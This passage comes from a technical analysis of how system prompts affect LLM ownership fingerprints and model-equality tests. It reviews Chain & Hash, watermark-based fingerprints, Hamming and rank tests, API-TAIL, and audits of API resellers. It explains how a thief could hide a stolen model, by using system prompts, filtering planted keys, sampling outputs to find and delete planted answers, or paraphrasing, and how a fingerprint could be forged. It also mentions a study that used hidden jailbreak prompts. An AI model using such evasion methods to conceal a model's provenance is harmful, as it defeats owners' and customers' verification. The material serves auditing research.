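Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all ten answers at no more than (1/256)¹⁰, but their rule requires only two correct answers out of ten to establish ownership. A forger could find ten questions that a model already answers with phrases from the list, then make trivial edits to one question to get new hashes for the whole set. Two or more answers would match the hashes about once in 1,500 tries, and a computer can make that many tries in well under a second. Requiring more correct answers would make forgery much harder, but it would also make the test easier to defeat with a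 system prompt.

A response needs only to *begin with* the assigned answer to pass. Most of the answers are only a few tokens long, so this rule avoids the collapse in the 50-token example, but it makes the result depend entirely on the response's opening words.

### Seven system prompts

Russinovich and colleagues tested seven system prompts, which affect those opening words differently. The replies below are invented examples for a question whose assigned answer is "Absolutely".

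| Label | Instruction | Likely reply | Effect on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Be a helpful AI assistant | Absolutely. | Usually none |
| Courteous | Always answer courteously | Thank you for asking! Absolutely. | Polite words come first |
| Pirate | Always answer like a pirate | Aye, that be true! | Different vocabulary |
| Prefix | Begin with "I am a helpful AI assistant." | I am a helpful AI assistant. Absolutely. | A fixed sentence comes first |
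| DAN | Take the name DAN and a snarky tone | Oh, obviously. | Different vocabulary |
| Weather | Refuse anything not about the weather, in a set sentence | I only answer questions about the weather. | Refusal replaces the answer |
| Answer | Begin with "ANSWER:" | ANSWER: Absolutely. | A fixed label comes first |

These system prompts are ordinary instructions rather than attacks. A shop might well ask the model to be courteous, and a weather service would have good reason to make it refuse questions about anything else.

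The main measure is fingerprint strength, the probability that the model gives the expected answer tokens. Without the system prompts, it was between 93.8% and 100% in the four models tested. In models trained without varied system prompts, strength dropped sharply under the seven prompts. It remained moderate in Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the Helper prompt, while some other prompts reduced it to zero. The fingerprint failed in every model under the pirate and weather prompts.

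### Training the model to override the prompt

To fix this, Russinovich and colleagues trained the fingerprint under many system prompts. They had GPT-4 write a varied set, put each one in front of every secret question, and kept the assigned answer the same. The model thus learns to ignore the system prompt when answering these ten questions. To keep it from ignoring system prompts elsewhere, they also trained on ordinary questions paired with the model's original responses, and penalised any drift from the original probabilities.

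This kept strength above 99% under all seven system prompts for random questions, which consist of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Natural questions, which are proper sentences about unusual subjects, averaged 82.8% and varied more. They also needed more than the six training prompts that were enough for random questions. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a model can respond to a string of random tokens and ignore everything around it. However, a thief can filter out gibberish before it reaches the model more easily than an odd but grammatical question.

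GPT-4 probably wrote at least some training prompts that resembled the test prompts, since asking a model to talk like a pirate is a common example. The seven test prompts are also just a sentence or two long. The result shows that a fingerprint can withstand short instructions about style, format and scope, but not whether it can withstand a commercial prompt of several thousand words.

The paper also reports how many trials the owner needs for a 99% chance of two different correct answers. A single trial can be enough, so a trial is apparently a full round of ten questions. Random questions needed one trial for every model and prompt. Natural questions usually needed one or two, but Phi-3-Mini needed 21 under the pirate prompt. (The text gives an average of 1.7 for natural questions, though the values in the appendix average 2.4.)

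A thief may also train the stolen model further. The paper claims that random questions survive this training better than natural ones, but its own example contradicts the claim. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on medical conversations, random questions needed up to 25 trials and natural ones at most 2, and the paper's table has the same numbers. The claim does hold for the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no instruction training when it received the fingerprint. Random questions never needed more than 6 trials there, while natural questions needed up to 270, with the highest figure coming from the "ANSWER:" prompt after general instruction training. Oddly, the instruct model's worst result, 25 trials, came with no system prompt. The fingerprint may have become tied to the presence of some system prompt, but one result is too little evidence to tell.

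### How other planted fingerprints fared

Russinovich and colleagues tested the scheme of Xu and colleagues with the same system prompts, using Xu and colleagues' code to plant ten keys in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The fingerprint was strong with no system prompt and with the Helper prompt. Its strength fell below 0.04 under the courteous prompt, which was enough to hide the model from its owner, and below 0.0001 under the others.

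They also tested *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), a scheme that plants thousands of key-answer pairs in one model. The keys are ordinary sentences, and each answer starts with a plausible token that the model wouldn't normally choose. The success rate was 100% under the Helper prompt and below 10% under stylistic prompts such as the pirate prompt. An option that trains the fingerprint in the model's chat format brought the rate back to about 90%, but the model then no longer reliably followed its system prompt on normal questions, which is a serious side effect in a product whose customers use system prompts to control it.

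Nasery and colleagues found a smaller loss in their own test. A system prompt or similar wrapper cut detection from 99.2% to 55.1% with 1,024 pairs, and from 99.3% to 54.2% with 4,096 pairs. After training with a set of system prompts, detection under a wrapper was 98.5% and 98.6%, respectively. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap between 55% and "below 10%". Nasery and colleagues mostly used Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no instruction training, which makes it less likely to follow an instruction to change its style. The wrappers may also have been milder.

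Neither team was neutral about the other's scheme, so a third comparison is useful. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) provide one in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, though they were promoting their own scheme and so weren't quite neutral either. They planted both fingerprints in three instruction-tuned models and ran each detection test five times. The table gives the share of those runs in which the test found the fingerprint, for Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in that order.

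| System prompt | Scheme of Xu and colleagues | Scheme of Nasery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the question first | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Reason first | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Advertise the company's name first | 0.0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Answer only in English | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Leaked GPT-5 prompt, "Robot" personality | 1.0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 1.0 |
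| Leaked GPT-5 prompt, standard personality | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 1.0 |
| Talk like a pirate | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.8 |
| Answer only questions about the weather | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 1.0 |

Pirate and weather prompts again defeated the older scheme in every model, but milder prompts mostly didn't. The scheme looks better here than it did under Russinovich and colleagues' courteous prompt, partly because Gloaguen and colleagues counted the fingerprint as found if just one of eight keys worked.

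The results in the right-hand column are stranger. In Llama-3.1-8B, a request to acknowledge the question hid the fingerprint completely, while an instruction to refuse nearly everything did not. The size of the stylistic change can't explain this difference. The long training may have made this model insensitive to some instructions and not others, but this is a guess.

Some planted answers may also have survived where that column shows zero. Gloaguen and colleagues' version of the scheme requires an exact match with the whole trained reply, which can run to several sentences, and the longer the reply, the less likely an exact match becomes. Because an unrelated model might match up to a third of the pairs by chance, the test requires about 401 matches out of 1,024. A system prompt that left 35% of the planted answers intact would therefore score 0.0, while the 55.1% that Nasery and colleagues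 found, in their own version of the test, would pass. Whether a drop in the match rate makes the test fail depends on the threshold the verifier sets.

### Ten questions under one system prompt

Chain & Hash sets the bar low, at two out of ten. If each question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

P(at least 2 of 10) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

At p = 0.9, the test misses a true copy about once in 110 million attempts. Under the courteous prompt, the highest match rate for Xu and colleagues' fingerprint was p = 0.04, and at that rate a copy would pass only 5.8% of the time. Their own rule requires only one match, but with ten keys it would still detect only about a third of copies.

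The formula treats the ten questions as independent. For a fixed system prompt this is reasonable, because the owner sends ten separate queries and the random draws don't affect each other. But the owner doesn't know the system prompt, and all ten queries go through the same one. The chance of finding a stolen copy is really an average over the prompts a thief might use:

power = Σₛ P(s) × P(at least 2 of 10 correct, given s)

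Suppose nine thieves in ten use a system prompt that leaves every planted answer intact, and the tenth uses a pirate prompt that destroys them all. The average success rate per question is still 0.9, but the test now misses one stolen copy in ten instead of one in 110 million. Asking a hundred questions wouldn't help, because the tenth thief's model would fail all of them.

In Russinovich and colleagues' data, natural questions had an average strength of 82.8%, and at that value the formula predicts about one miss in 900,000 rounds. But the average hid the case of Phi-3-Mini under the pirate prompt, which needed 21 rounds because nearly every question was failing at once.

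A thief who knows how these tests work can try several system prompts and keep the one that hides the model best, so a test's lowest strength across plausible prompts is a better guide than its average. An owner who gets no matches should also try the questions in other forms and on other products from the same company, which may run under different system prompts, before concluding that the model wasn't stolen.

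Dependence between questions can also cause false alarms, though Chain & Hash limits them. An unrelated model whose system prompt makes it open every reply with "Absolutely" will match any secret question to which the hash assigned that word. The chance that the hash assigned it to two or more of the ten questions is about 0.07%, which is about 15 times the false-alarm rate that Russinovich and colleagues calculate, but still small. If the owner had instead chosen "Absolutely" as the answer to all ten questions, the unrelated model would match every one.

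### Searching the whole response

When other words come before the planted answer, a test can allow for this by accepting the answer anywhere in the response. It would then pass "ANSWER: Absolutely", the reply that opens with "I am a helpful AI assistant", and many courteous replies. It would still fail under the two prompts that broke the fingerprint in every model: the weather prompt, because a refusal doesn't contain the answer, and the pirate prompt, because the model says "Aye" instead.

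Searching the whole response for the answer also makes false matches more common. "Sure" and "Absolutely" are ordinary words, and a program that ignores capitalization would find "sure" inside "measure" and "pressure". Under the "begins with" rule, Russinovich and colleagues' false-alarm rate is about 0.0045%. If the answer appeared anywhere in 5% of an unrelated model's responses, the false-alarm rate for at least two matches out of ten would be 8.6%, almost 2,000 times as high.

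The verifier can compensate by requiring more matches. With the same 5%, a threshold of five out of ten reduces false alarms to about 0.006%, and a true copy with a strength of 0.9 would still pass more than 99.9% of the time. But the 5% depends on the system prompt. Longer answers contain more words that could match by chance, and a chatty persona is more likely to say "absolutely", so a threshold that suits a terse assistant may be too low for a chatty one.

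A rare answer avoids this problem, because hardly any innocent model will write ハリネズミ in reply to an English-speaking customer, wherever the program looks. But rare answers are easy for a thief to spot. Gloaguen and colleagues used a small GPT-5 model to flag suspicious text, and it caught both the keys and the answers of Xu and colleagues' scheme, with false positives below 3%. A thief could block them with a similar filter. Russinovich and colleagues found that the planted answer also leaks out in ordinary use. It appeared three times in 10,000 outputs generated from an empty input, and more often after a "#", so a thief could find it by sampling and then delete it.

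Rewording is even harder to deal with. Russinovich and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the fingerprinted model's responses, which has much the same effect as a system prompt that changes the tone. Only two of the ten answers survived. They point out that two is still enough to claim ownership, but it is barely enough. If each answer has a 20% chance of surviving, at least two will survive about 62% of the time, and the copy will go undetected otherwise. They reasonably add that paraphrasing every response is expensive and that a thief with a strong enough paraphraser could simply use that model instead, but a system prompt costs far less.

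### A signal spread over many answers

Gloaguen and colleagues replace fixed answers with a slight bias in word choice, which the owner detects by counting over many responses. Their scheme builds on an existing kind of watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text. A secret key and the preceding token determine which tokens in the vocabulary are green (25% in their experiments) and which are red. The watermark makes green tokens more likely, and in the scheme's standard setting it multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 55.

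A watermark normally works through the software that picks the tokens, which a thief could replace. Gloaguen and colleagues instead train the model to imitate the watermarked probabilities, so the bias is in the weights. The watermark is "semantically conditioned", meaning that the model learns to imitate those probabilities only in one subject area or language (French in the main experiments) and to keep its original probabilities elsewhere.

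To check a suspect, the owner sends it 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the responses together and counts the green tokens. In a text of n tokens without the watermark, about a quarter should be green. The test measures how far the observed share g departs from that, relative to chance (leaving out a correction to the variance):

Z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

The owner claims the model as their own if Z exceeds about 3.1, which should happen once in a thousand tests of an unrelated model. If g is 27%, a single response of 200 tokens gives Z = 0.65, which is too low to support a claim. With the same share, 10,000 tokens give Z = 4.6, so even a weak bias becomes clear with enough text.

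A watermark test that counts green tokens can tolerate a change of system prompt that would make an exact-match test fail. Starting a response with "ANSWER:" or a greeting has little effect, because those tokens are a tiny part of the total. A model told to write as a French pirate still has to choose thousands of words. The false-alarm rate also shouldn't depend much on the system prompt, since an unrelated model has no tendency to choose a secret key's green tokens in any style.

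Gloaguen and colleagues tried the eight system prompts in the table above on the same three models. Their test found the fingerprint in every run and never flagged the models without it. The instruction to answer only in English was meant to switch the watermark off. The replies were mostly in English, but they still carried a weaker signal because the questions were in French, and 1,000 responses were enough to detect it.

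With only five runs per prompt and model, five successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true detection rate as low as 55%. Pooling all 120 runs raises that lower limit to about 97.5%, provided the rate is much the same for every combination. The evidence is therefore good for these eight prompts taken together but weaker for any one of them.

The choice of prompts also leaves gaps. Gloaguen and colleagues' weather prompt says only to answer weather-related questions, while Russinovich and colleagues' version supplies the exact words of the refusal. A model that obeyed the stricter version would return the same sentence a thousand times, and because the detector ignores duplicates, it would have almost nothing to count. A prompt that demanded one-word answers, or a choice among fixed options, would also give the detector too little text. The owner could send more questions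 in the one-word case, but more identical refusals would not help. Such a prompt would make the model useless as a general assistant, but the model could still be useful as a narrow product.

The watermark also makes the model's French answers worse. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell by only one to three percentage points, but when a small GPT-5 model rated ordinary French answers from 0 to 10, the average dropped from 6.90 to 4.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.10 to 3.18 for Llama-3.2-1B. A weaker watermark would do less damage but take more questions to detect. A thief who learned which language or subject carries the signal could block that language or subject, but would lose the customers who use it.

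The scheme helps only an owner who planted the signal before others obtained the model. A customer who wants to check whether they are getting the advertised model, or a researcher who wants to know whether it has changed, usually has no planted signal to look for and must compare responses instead.

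## Why can a statistical test flag an honest provider that adds a system prompt?

A two-sample test compares a batch of responses from a service with a batch from a reference copy of the advertised model. It estimates how often two batches from the same output distribution would differ at least that much by chance. If this would happen less than, for example, 5% of the time, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. An honest provider's system prompt can change the output distribution without changing the model, so the rejection is statistically correct but should not be read as evidence of a different model.

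Collecting more responses makes this mistake more likely. When the two distributions are the same, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% regardless of sample size. But an instruction to be courteous changes the distribution of responses, and a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect that change. With enough responses, a sensitive test will flag almost every honest provider that uses such a prompt.

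### Matching words by position

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that most later audits have reused or tried to beat. In their main simulations, the verifier has 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue. The verifier collects 250 responses from the service and 250 from the reference copy, an average of ten per prompt, and cuts them off at 50 tokens. The similarity of two responses to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (the Hamming kernel). The distance between the batches, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

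distance = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the service's batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, the service's responses resemble the reference responses as much as the reference responses resemble each other, so the distance is close to zero.

Suppose the reference copy always answers "Paris is the capital of France", and an honest service runs the same model with an instruction to begin with "ANSWER:". The verifier compares the first six words. Any two reference responses agree in all six positions, and so do any two from the service. But the added word shifts the rest of the service's answer by one position, so none of its words match the reference. The distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 0) = 12, the maximum for six positions. A different model that always answered "Paris is the capital city of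 France" would match the reference in the first four positions, for a distance of 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. By this measure, the honest service is three times as far from the reference as the different model.

The verifier can use a permutation test to judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance. It pools the two batches, splits the responses at random into two new batches, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original. In the example, with ten responses per batch, only 2 of the 184,756 possible splits give a distance of 12, so asking a single question ten times is enough to flag the honest service.

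*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar case with a real service. The paper compared a local copy of Mistral-7B with the one on Hugging Face's inference service, which left out the space at the start of each response. The Hamming test flagged the service 100% of the time. Restoring the space reduced that to 21%.

The substitutions the test is meant to catch often have subtler effects than a misplaced space. Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% across a range of lower-precision and watermarked copies, but the results varied widely between models. Against copies stored at 8-bit precision, power was 100% for Llama-3 70B and 6% for Gemma-2 9B, barely above the false-alarm rate. An ordinary system prompt could easily produce a larger distance than a real substitution of this kind.

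Gao and colleagues tried to match the services' hidden text by comparing the input token counts the services reported with the counts for their own local inputs. Llama-3.1's standard chat template adds the current date, and the counts showed that the services weren't using that template, so the team used the older Llama-3 template instead. By October 2024, one provider, Together AI, had switched to the version with the date. A reference batch from before the switch would no longer have matched, although the model was the same. Comparing token counts is useful, but it can't detect a system prompt that the provider leaves out of the reported total.

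In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) from nine companies, and flagged 11. Some of those were further from Meta's published weights than a different model would be. The distance for Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Perplexity's sample responses suggest a reason other than a system prompt, because they were noticeably less varied, as they would be at a lower temperature.

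### Ranking each response

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues compares whole responses rather than individual positions. The verifier sends each question to the service once and to the reference copy 100 times, then scores every response. At each position in a response, the reference model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and less probable tokens raise the score.

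Next, the verifier finds where the service's response falls among the 100 reference responses:

r = (number of reference responses with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model in the same way, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With n questions, the verifier sorts the n values of r from lowest to highest and measures how far they are from an even spread, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

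ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The "ANSWER:" prompt can also make this test flag an honest provider. Suppose the reference model, which has no such instruction, ranks "ANSWER:" 5,000th among possible first tokens. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so in a 30-token response that one token adds 0.28 to the average log rank. An ordinary response with 27 tokens ranked first and three ranked second scores only 0.07. If the added token makes the prefixed response score higher than all 100 reference responses on each of 100 questions, every r is 1 and ω² is about 33, far above the value of about 0.46 needed to reject at the 5% level.

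The rank test copes better with trivial formatting differences, flagging the Mistral service with the missing space in only 19% of trials. But Zhu and colleagues include "prompt injection" in their alternative hypothesis, the set of things the test should detect, so they didn't design it to tolerate system prompts. In one experiment, they secretly gave two models one of three jailbreak prompts, which instruct a model to drop its restrictions. They varied the share of affected responses from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. The average power was between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies.

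A customer would want to know about a hidden jailbreak prompt, so it is fair to count these detections as successes. However, the test cannot distinguish a jailbreak from an instruction to talk like a pirate, and Zhu and colleagues didn't try any harmless system prompts. Their results suggest that a hidden prompt that strongly changes style is easier to detect than the cost-cutting most customers worry about.

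### One configuration or many

Both tests compare the service with one exact configuration, meaning particular weights, input text and sampling settings. Statisticians call this a simple null hypothesis. The definition of an honest provider that Cai and colleagues use is of this kind, and they say that their use of the Hamming test assumes identical decoding parameters (temperature and similar settings). A composite null hypothesis instead accepts any configuration c in a set C of legitimate ones:

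simple: p_service(y | x) = p(y | s₀, x)

composite: p_service(y | x) = p_c(y | x) for at least one c in C

Gao and colleagues used a small composite null hypothesis in their audit. They accepted Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision, collected a reference batch for each, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. This limits false alarms because an honest endpoint that matches one of the two configurations will rarely differ significantly from that reference batch, and requiring a second significant difference can only make false alarms rarer. The same requirement can let dishonest providers through, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce the test's power. The two configurations differed only in precision, so the rule did not protect a provider that added its own system prompt from being flagged.

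An honest provider's output may also differ because of the inference backend, the software and hardware that run the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) showing that backends can change a model's outputs even when the weights and decoding parameters stay fixed. Hardware alone seems to have a modest effect. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of graphics card, the Hamming test rejected in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%, compared with the intended 5%. But for Llama-3.2-3B at two commercial hosts, Nebius and Novita, both tests rejected at least 94% of the time. The cause could be the precision, the chat template, a system prompt or the model itself.

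### The cost of each extra configuration

A verifier who allows for more configurations gets fewer false alarms but may also catch fewer dishonest providers. For example, a test might count odd-looking responses in a batch of 200. Suppose the right model produces 2 on average with default settings and 5 under a legitimate system prompt, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as they would for independent rare events. A verifier who considers only the default settings can flag any service with more than 5 odd responses and keep false alarms below 5% under those settings. If a dishonest provider averages 8, the test catches it 81% of the time, but it also flags the honest provider with the system prompt 38% of the time. Raising the threshold to 9 reduces that false alarm rate to 3%, but the test then catches the dishonest provider only 28% of the time.

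A single threshold depends only on the most extreme configuration allowed. Allowing a configuration that averages 3 odd responses would not change the threshold here, which is already 9, but allowing one that averages 20 would make the test nearly useless for every service. The rule that Gao and colleagues used avoids this problem by comparing the service with each configuration separately. Allowing a prompt that makes the model refuse almost everything then does little harm, because the outputs of a service that answers questions as usual look nothing like those refusals. But the verifier needs a reference batch for every configuration, and a dishonest provider can pass if its outputs resemble those of any one configuration.

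Some system prompts remove the differences in output that a test relies on. Suppose a service's prompt makes it answer every question that isn't about the weather with "I only answer questions about the weather." If the right model and a cheaper one both obey the prompt, their output distributions on those questions are identical. A test that uses only those questions must flag both models equally often, so its power can't exceed its false-alarm rate, even with a million questions. Questions about the weather might still reveal a difference, unless the prompt forces the same reply to those too.

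The set C can't include every possible system prompt either. A prompt could tell the right model to imitate the style and typical mistakes of a cheaper one, and if C included such prompts, a verifier could hardly ever rule out that the provider was honest. Someone therefore has to decide which prompts a provider may reasonably add, because a statistical test can't determine this.

### Adjusting for the whole batch

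Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed their test, API-TAIL, to accept many configurations while losing less statistical power. They assume that legitimate settings shift all the responses in a batch together. A provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model leaves most responses unchanged, but a few stand out. API-TAIL therefore removes the common shift and then counts the responses that still stand out.

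The test starts by measuring how surprising each response is to the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "The" a probability of 0.2, their surprisals are 0.22 and 1.61. The expected surprisal is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.55, so "The" is 1.11 more surprising than expected. Adding up these differences over the whole response and dividing by their combined standard deviation gives a standardised score:

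z(T) = Σₜ (surprisal of token t − expected surprisal at t) / √(Σₜ variance of surprisal at t)

The verifier runs the claimed model over the returned text to get the token probabilities at temperature T. If that model produced the response at that temperature, z is roughly normally distributed and should exceed 3 about once in 740 responses.

An added prefix changes z considerably. Suppose the model, without the instruction, gives "ANSWER:" a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its surprisal is 9.2, about 8.7 more than expected. In a 30-token response whose other tokens are as uncertain as the choice between "Paris" and "The", the prefix raises z by about 2.9, almost to the limit of 3.

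API-TAIL then fits the temperature by trying every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picking the one at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. At a higher temperature, unlikely tokens become less surprising and the expected surprisal usually rises. If "ANSWER:" has raised every score by a similar amount, a higher fitted temperature can therefore cancel much of the increase. The fitted temperature may differ from the one the provider uses.

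After this adjustment, the verifier counts the responses with z above 3. To find out how many an honest service might produce, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 configurations. These covered different temperatures, sampling cut-offs, precisions and penalties for repeating words, and one default system prompt. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and took the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles.

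They tested endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through the routing service OpenRouter. The short-response setting fixed the temperature at 0.5 and limited responses to 30 tokens. The long-response setting used each provider's defaults and allowed 400 tokens. The table gives results for audits of 200 requests. Power is the probability of detecting a provider that sends 10% of those requests to the main substitute, an earlier Qwen release or a smaller Gemma model.

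| Setting | Threshold (atypical responses) | Highest false-alarm rate, ordinary endpoints | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

None of the 26 ordinary endpoints had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. Across all the substitutes Mei and colleagues tried, API-TAIL had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The three exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed model. In one of them, with long responses from the developer's own platform, power was 0.00, and doubling the number of requests didn't raise it.

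The older tests did much worse when Mei and colleagues calibrated them on the same configurations. In the short-response setting, both the Hamming test and the rank test had zero power against the main substitutes at the same 10% rate. They flagged almost nothing, with false-alarm rates of at most 0.005. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and gave the Hamming test only two responses per prompt from each side, which put it at a disadvantage. But it still had zero power when they ran it on the Qwen model with the usual ten responses per prompt and 11 configurations, even when the provider replaced a quarter of the responses.

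The likely explanation is that a test without temperature fitting needs a threshold high enough for every legitimate temperature at once. When Mei and colleagues removed the fitting step from API-TAIL, its own power fell to zero in three of the four settings. This shows how much power a test can lose when it has to allow for a broad set of configurations without adjusting for them. The older tests may still be useful against a provider that replaces the model entirely, which is the case Gao and colleagues studied.

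### An endpoint with its own system prompt

We can learn little about system prompts from the 26 ordinary endpoints, because Mei and colleagues excluded any endpoint whose provider documents adding one and analysed those separately. One excluded endpoint served Qwen3.8-27B with 8-bit weights, as many of the ordinary endpoints did, and only its documented system prompt kept it out of the ordinary group. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, even though one of the configurations used to set the threshold had a system prompt. The highest rate among the 17 ordinary Qwen endpoints was 3.5%.

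Allowing for one system prompt probably doesn't protect a provider that uses another. API-TAIL handles changes that affect all responses to a similar degree, but system prompts often affect some responses much more than others. For instance, an instruction to refuse coding questions would leave most responses in a mixed batch unaffected but make the coding answers very unlikely under a model without that instruction. After the temperature adjustment, a minority of responses would still stand out, which is the pattern the test uses to detect a provider that sends some requests to another model.

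Still, this result comes from one endpoint, in a preprint by a company presenting its own method. The percentages come from 4,000 simulated audits that reuse the same collection of responses, so they describe this endpoint precisely but are almost no evidence of how common the problem is. With only one endpoint tested and flagged, the true share of such endpoints that trigger the test could be as low as 2.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The paper also doesn't give the wording of the endpoint's prompt or of the default prompt in the calibration set, so it isn't clear how different they were.

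No one has independently confirmed which model the endpoint runs. It might add a system prompt and also serve a different model some of the time. Running Qwen3.8-27B locally with the endpoint's system prompt would help distinguish these possibilities, but Mei and colleagues report no such experiment. A similar number of atypical responses would suggest that the prompt causes them. The assumption that the ordinary endpoints are honest also rests on provider information and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting.

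API-TAIL flagged a second endpoint with a documented system prompt, this one serving Gemma, in 0.4% of audits with short responses and 52.5% of audits with long ones. The endpoint also stored its weights at 4-bit precision and ignored the requested temperature, so the prompt may not be responsible. Three other Gemma endpoints with both of those features had flag rates of 2% to 36% on long responses. The 52.5% rate is therefore weak evidence that the prompt had an additional effect, and the 0.4% rate shows that a documented system prompt doesn't always trigger the test.

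Better evidence for the general problem comes from a setting unrelated to prompts, a penalty that discourages the model from reusing words. Qwen's developer applies this penalty on its own endpoint, according to earlier measurements by Mei and colleagues. When Mei and colleagues removed all the penalty configurations from the calibration set, the false-alarm rate for that endpoint on short responses rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. There is less reason to doubt that a developer's own service runs the advertised model, so the test seems to have flagged an honest provider because the verifier hadn't anticipated its settings.

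### Audits of resellers and gateways

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them, often at a discount. The paper found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of models. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to the wrong model. The Hamming test rejected in 40 of 66 comparisons across four sets of questions.

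The audit didn't control for added system prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared each reseller with the official service using the same questions and, where possible, the same settings, which amounts to a simple null hypothesis. They also checked the Hamming test on three honest endpoints of their own, where it raised false alarms 4.67% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But the paper doesn't describe any of these endpoints as having an added system prompt. The check therefore shows that the false alarm rate is about right when an honest service has the expected configuration, but not how often the test would flag an honest service with a different one.

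Zhang and colleagues say that a difference in outputs doesn't identify its cause, and they list "silent prompt preprocessing" among the details they can't definitively distinguish. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they don't claim to know the seller's intent.

The results for Gemini-2.5-flash show why that caution is necessary. The fingerprint matched the right model at all three resellers, so they may have been serving the advertised model, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.8% on the official service to about 37%. The Hamming test found a difference in 8 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off or cut back extended reasoning to save money, and mention altered prompts as another possibility.

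Some of the fingerprint matches are also open to doubt. At two resellers, the responses sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Yet accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than on the official service. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this drop is much smaller than expected for such a small model. In their tests, the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B solved only 3.3% of the same problems. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its database, so it could have matched GPT-5 responses to GLM-4-9B if a system prompt had changed their style. The resellers could also have used a stronger substitute, and the audit can't rule out either explanation.

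Gateways, which offer many companies' models through a single interface, raise a similar problem because they can also change a request before passing it on. Mei and colleagues cite both the reseller study and a 2026 audit by Guanjie Lin, Wan and colleagues, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, as evidence of deceptive claims and opaque routing. In any such audit, a difference in outputs is evidence of a different model only to the extent that the auditors have ruled out added instructions.

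Whether this matters depends on how the customer will use the result. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an endpoint if it fails any stage of their checks, which include the Hamming test. This is sensible for someone choosing where to run an experiment, since an undisclosed system prompt could spoil the results as badly as a different model. But a customer who wants to accuse the reseller of selling the wrong model needs evidence that rules out a system prompt as the cause.

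## Which traces of a model survive a change of system prompt?

An intrinsic fingerprint is a regularity in a model's outputs that nobody put there on purpose. A model might refuse dangerous requests in the same words every time, or nearly always pick 47 when a user asks for a random number. Unlike with a planted fingerprint, the owner doesn't have to prepare it, so a customer can look for one in any model. But system prompts also produce regularities, and the verifier has to separate these from the model's own.

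One way to do this is to collect each known model's responses under many system prompts. For model m, the verifier then estimates an average output distribution in place of the distribution under a single prompt:

p(y | m, x) = Σₛ P(s) × p(y | m, s, x)

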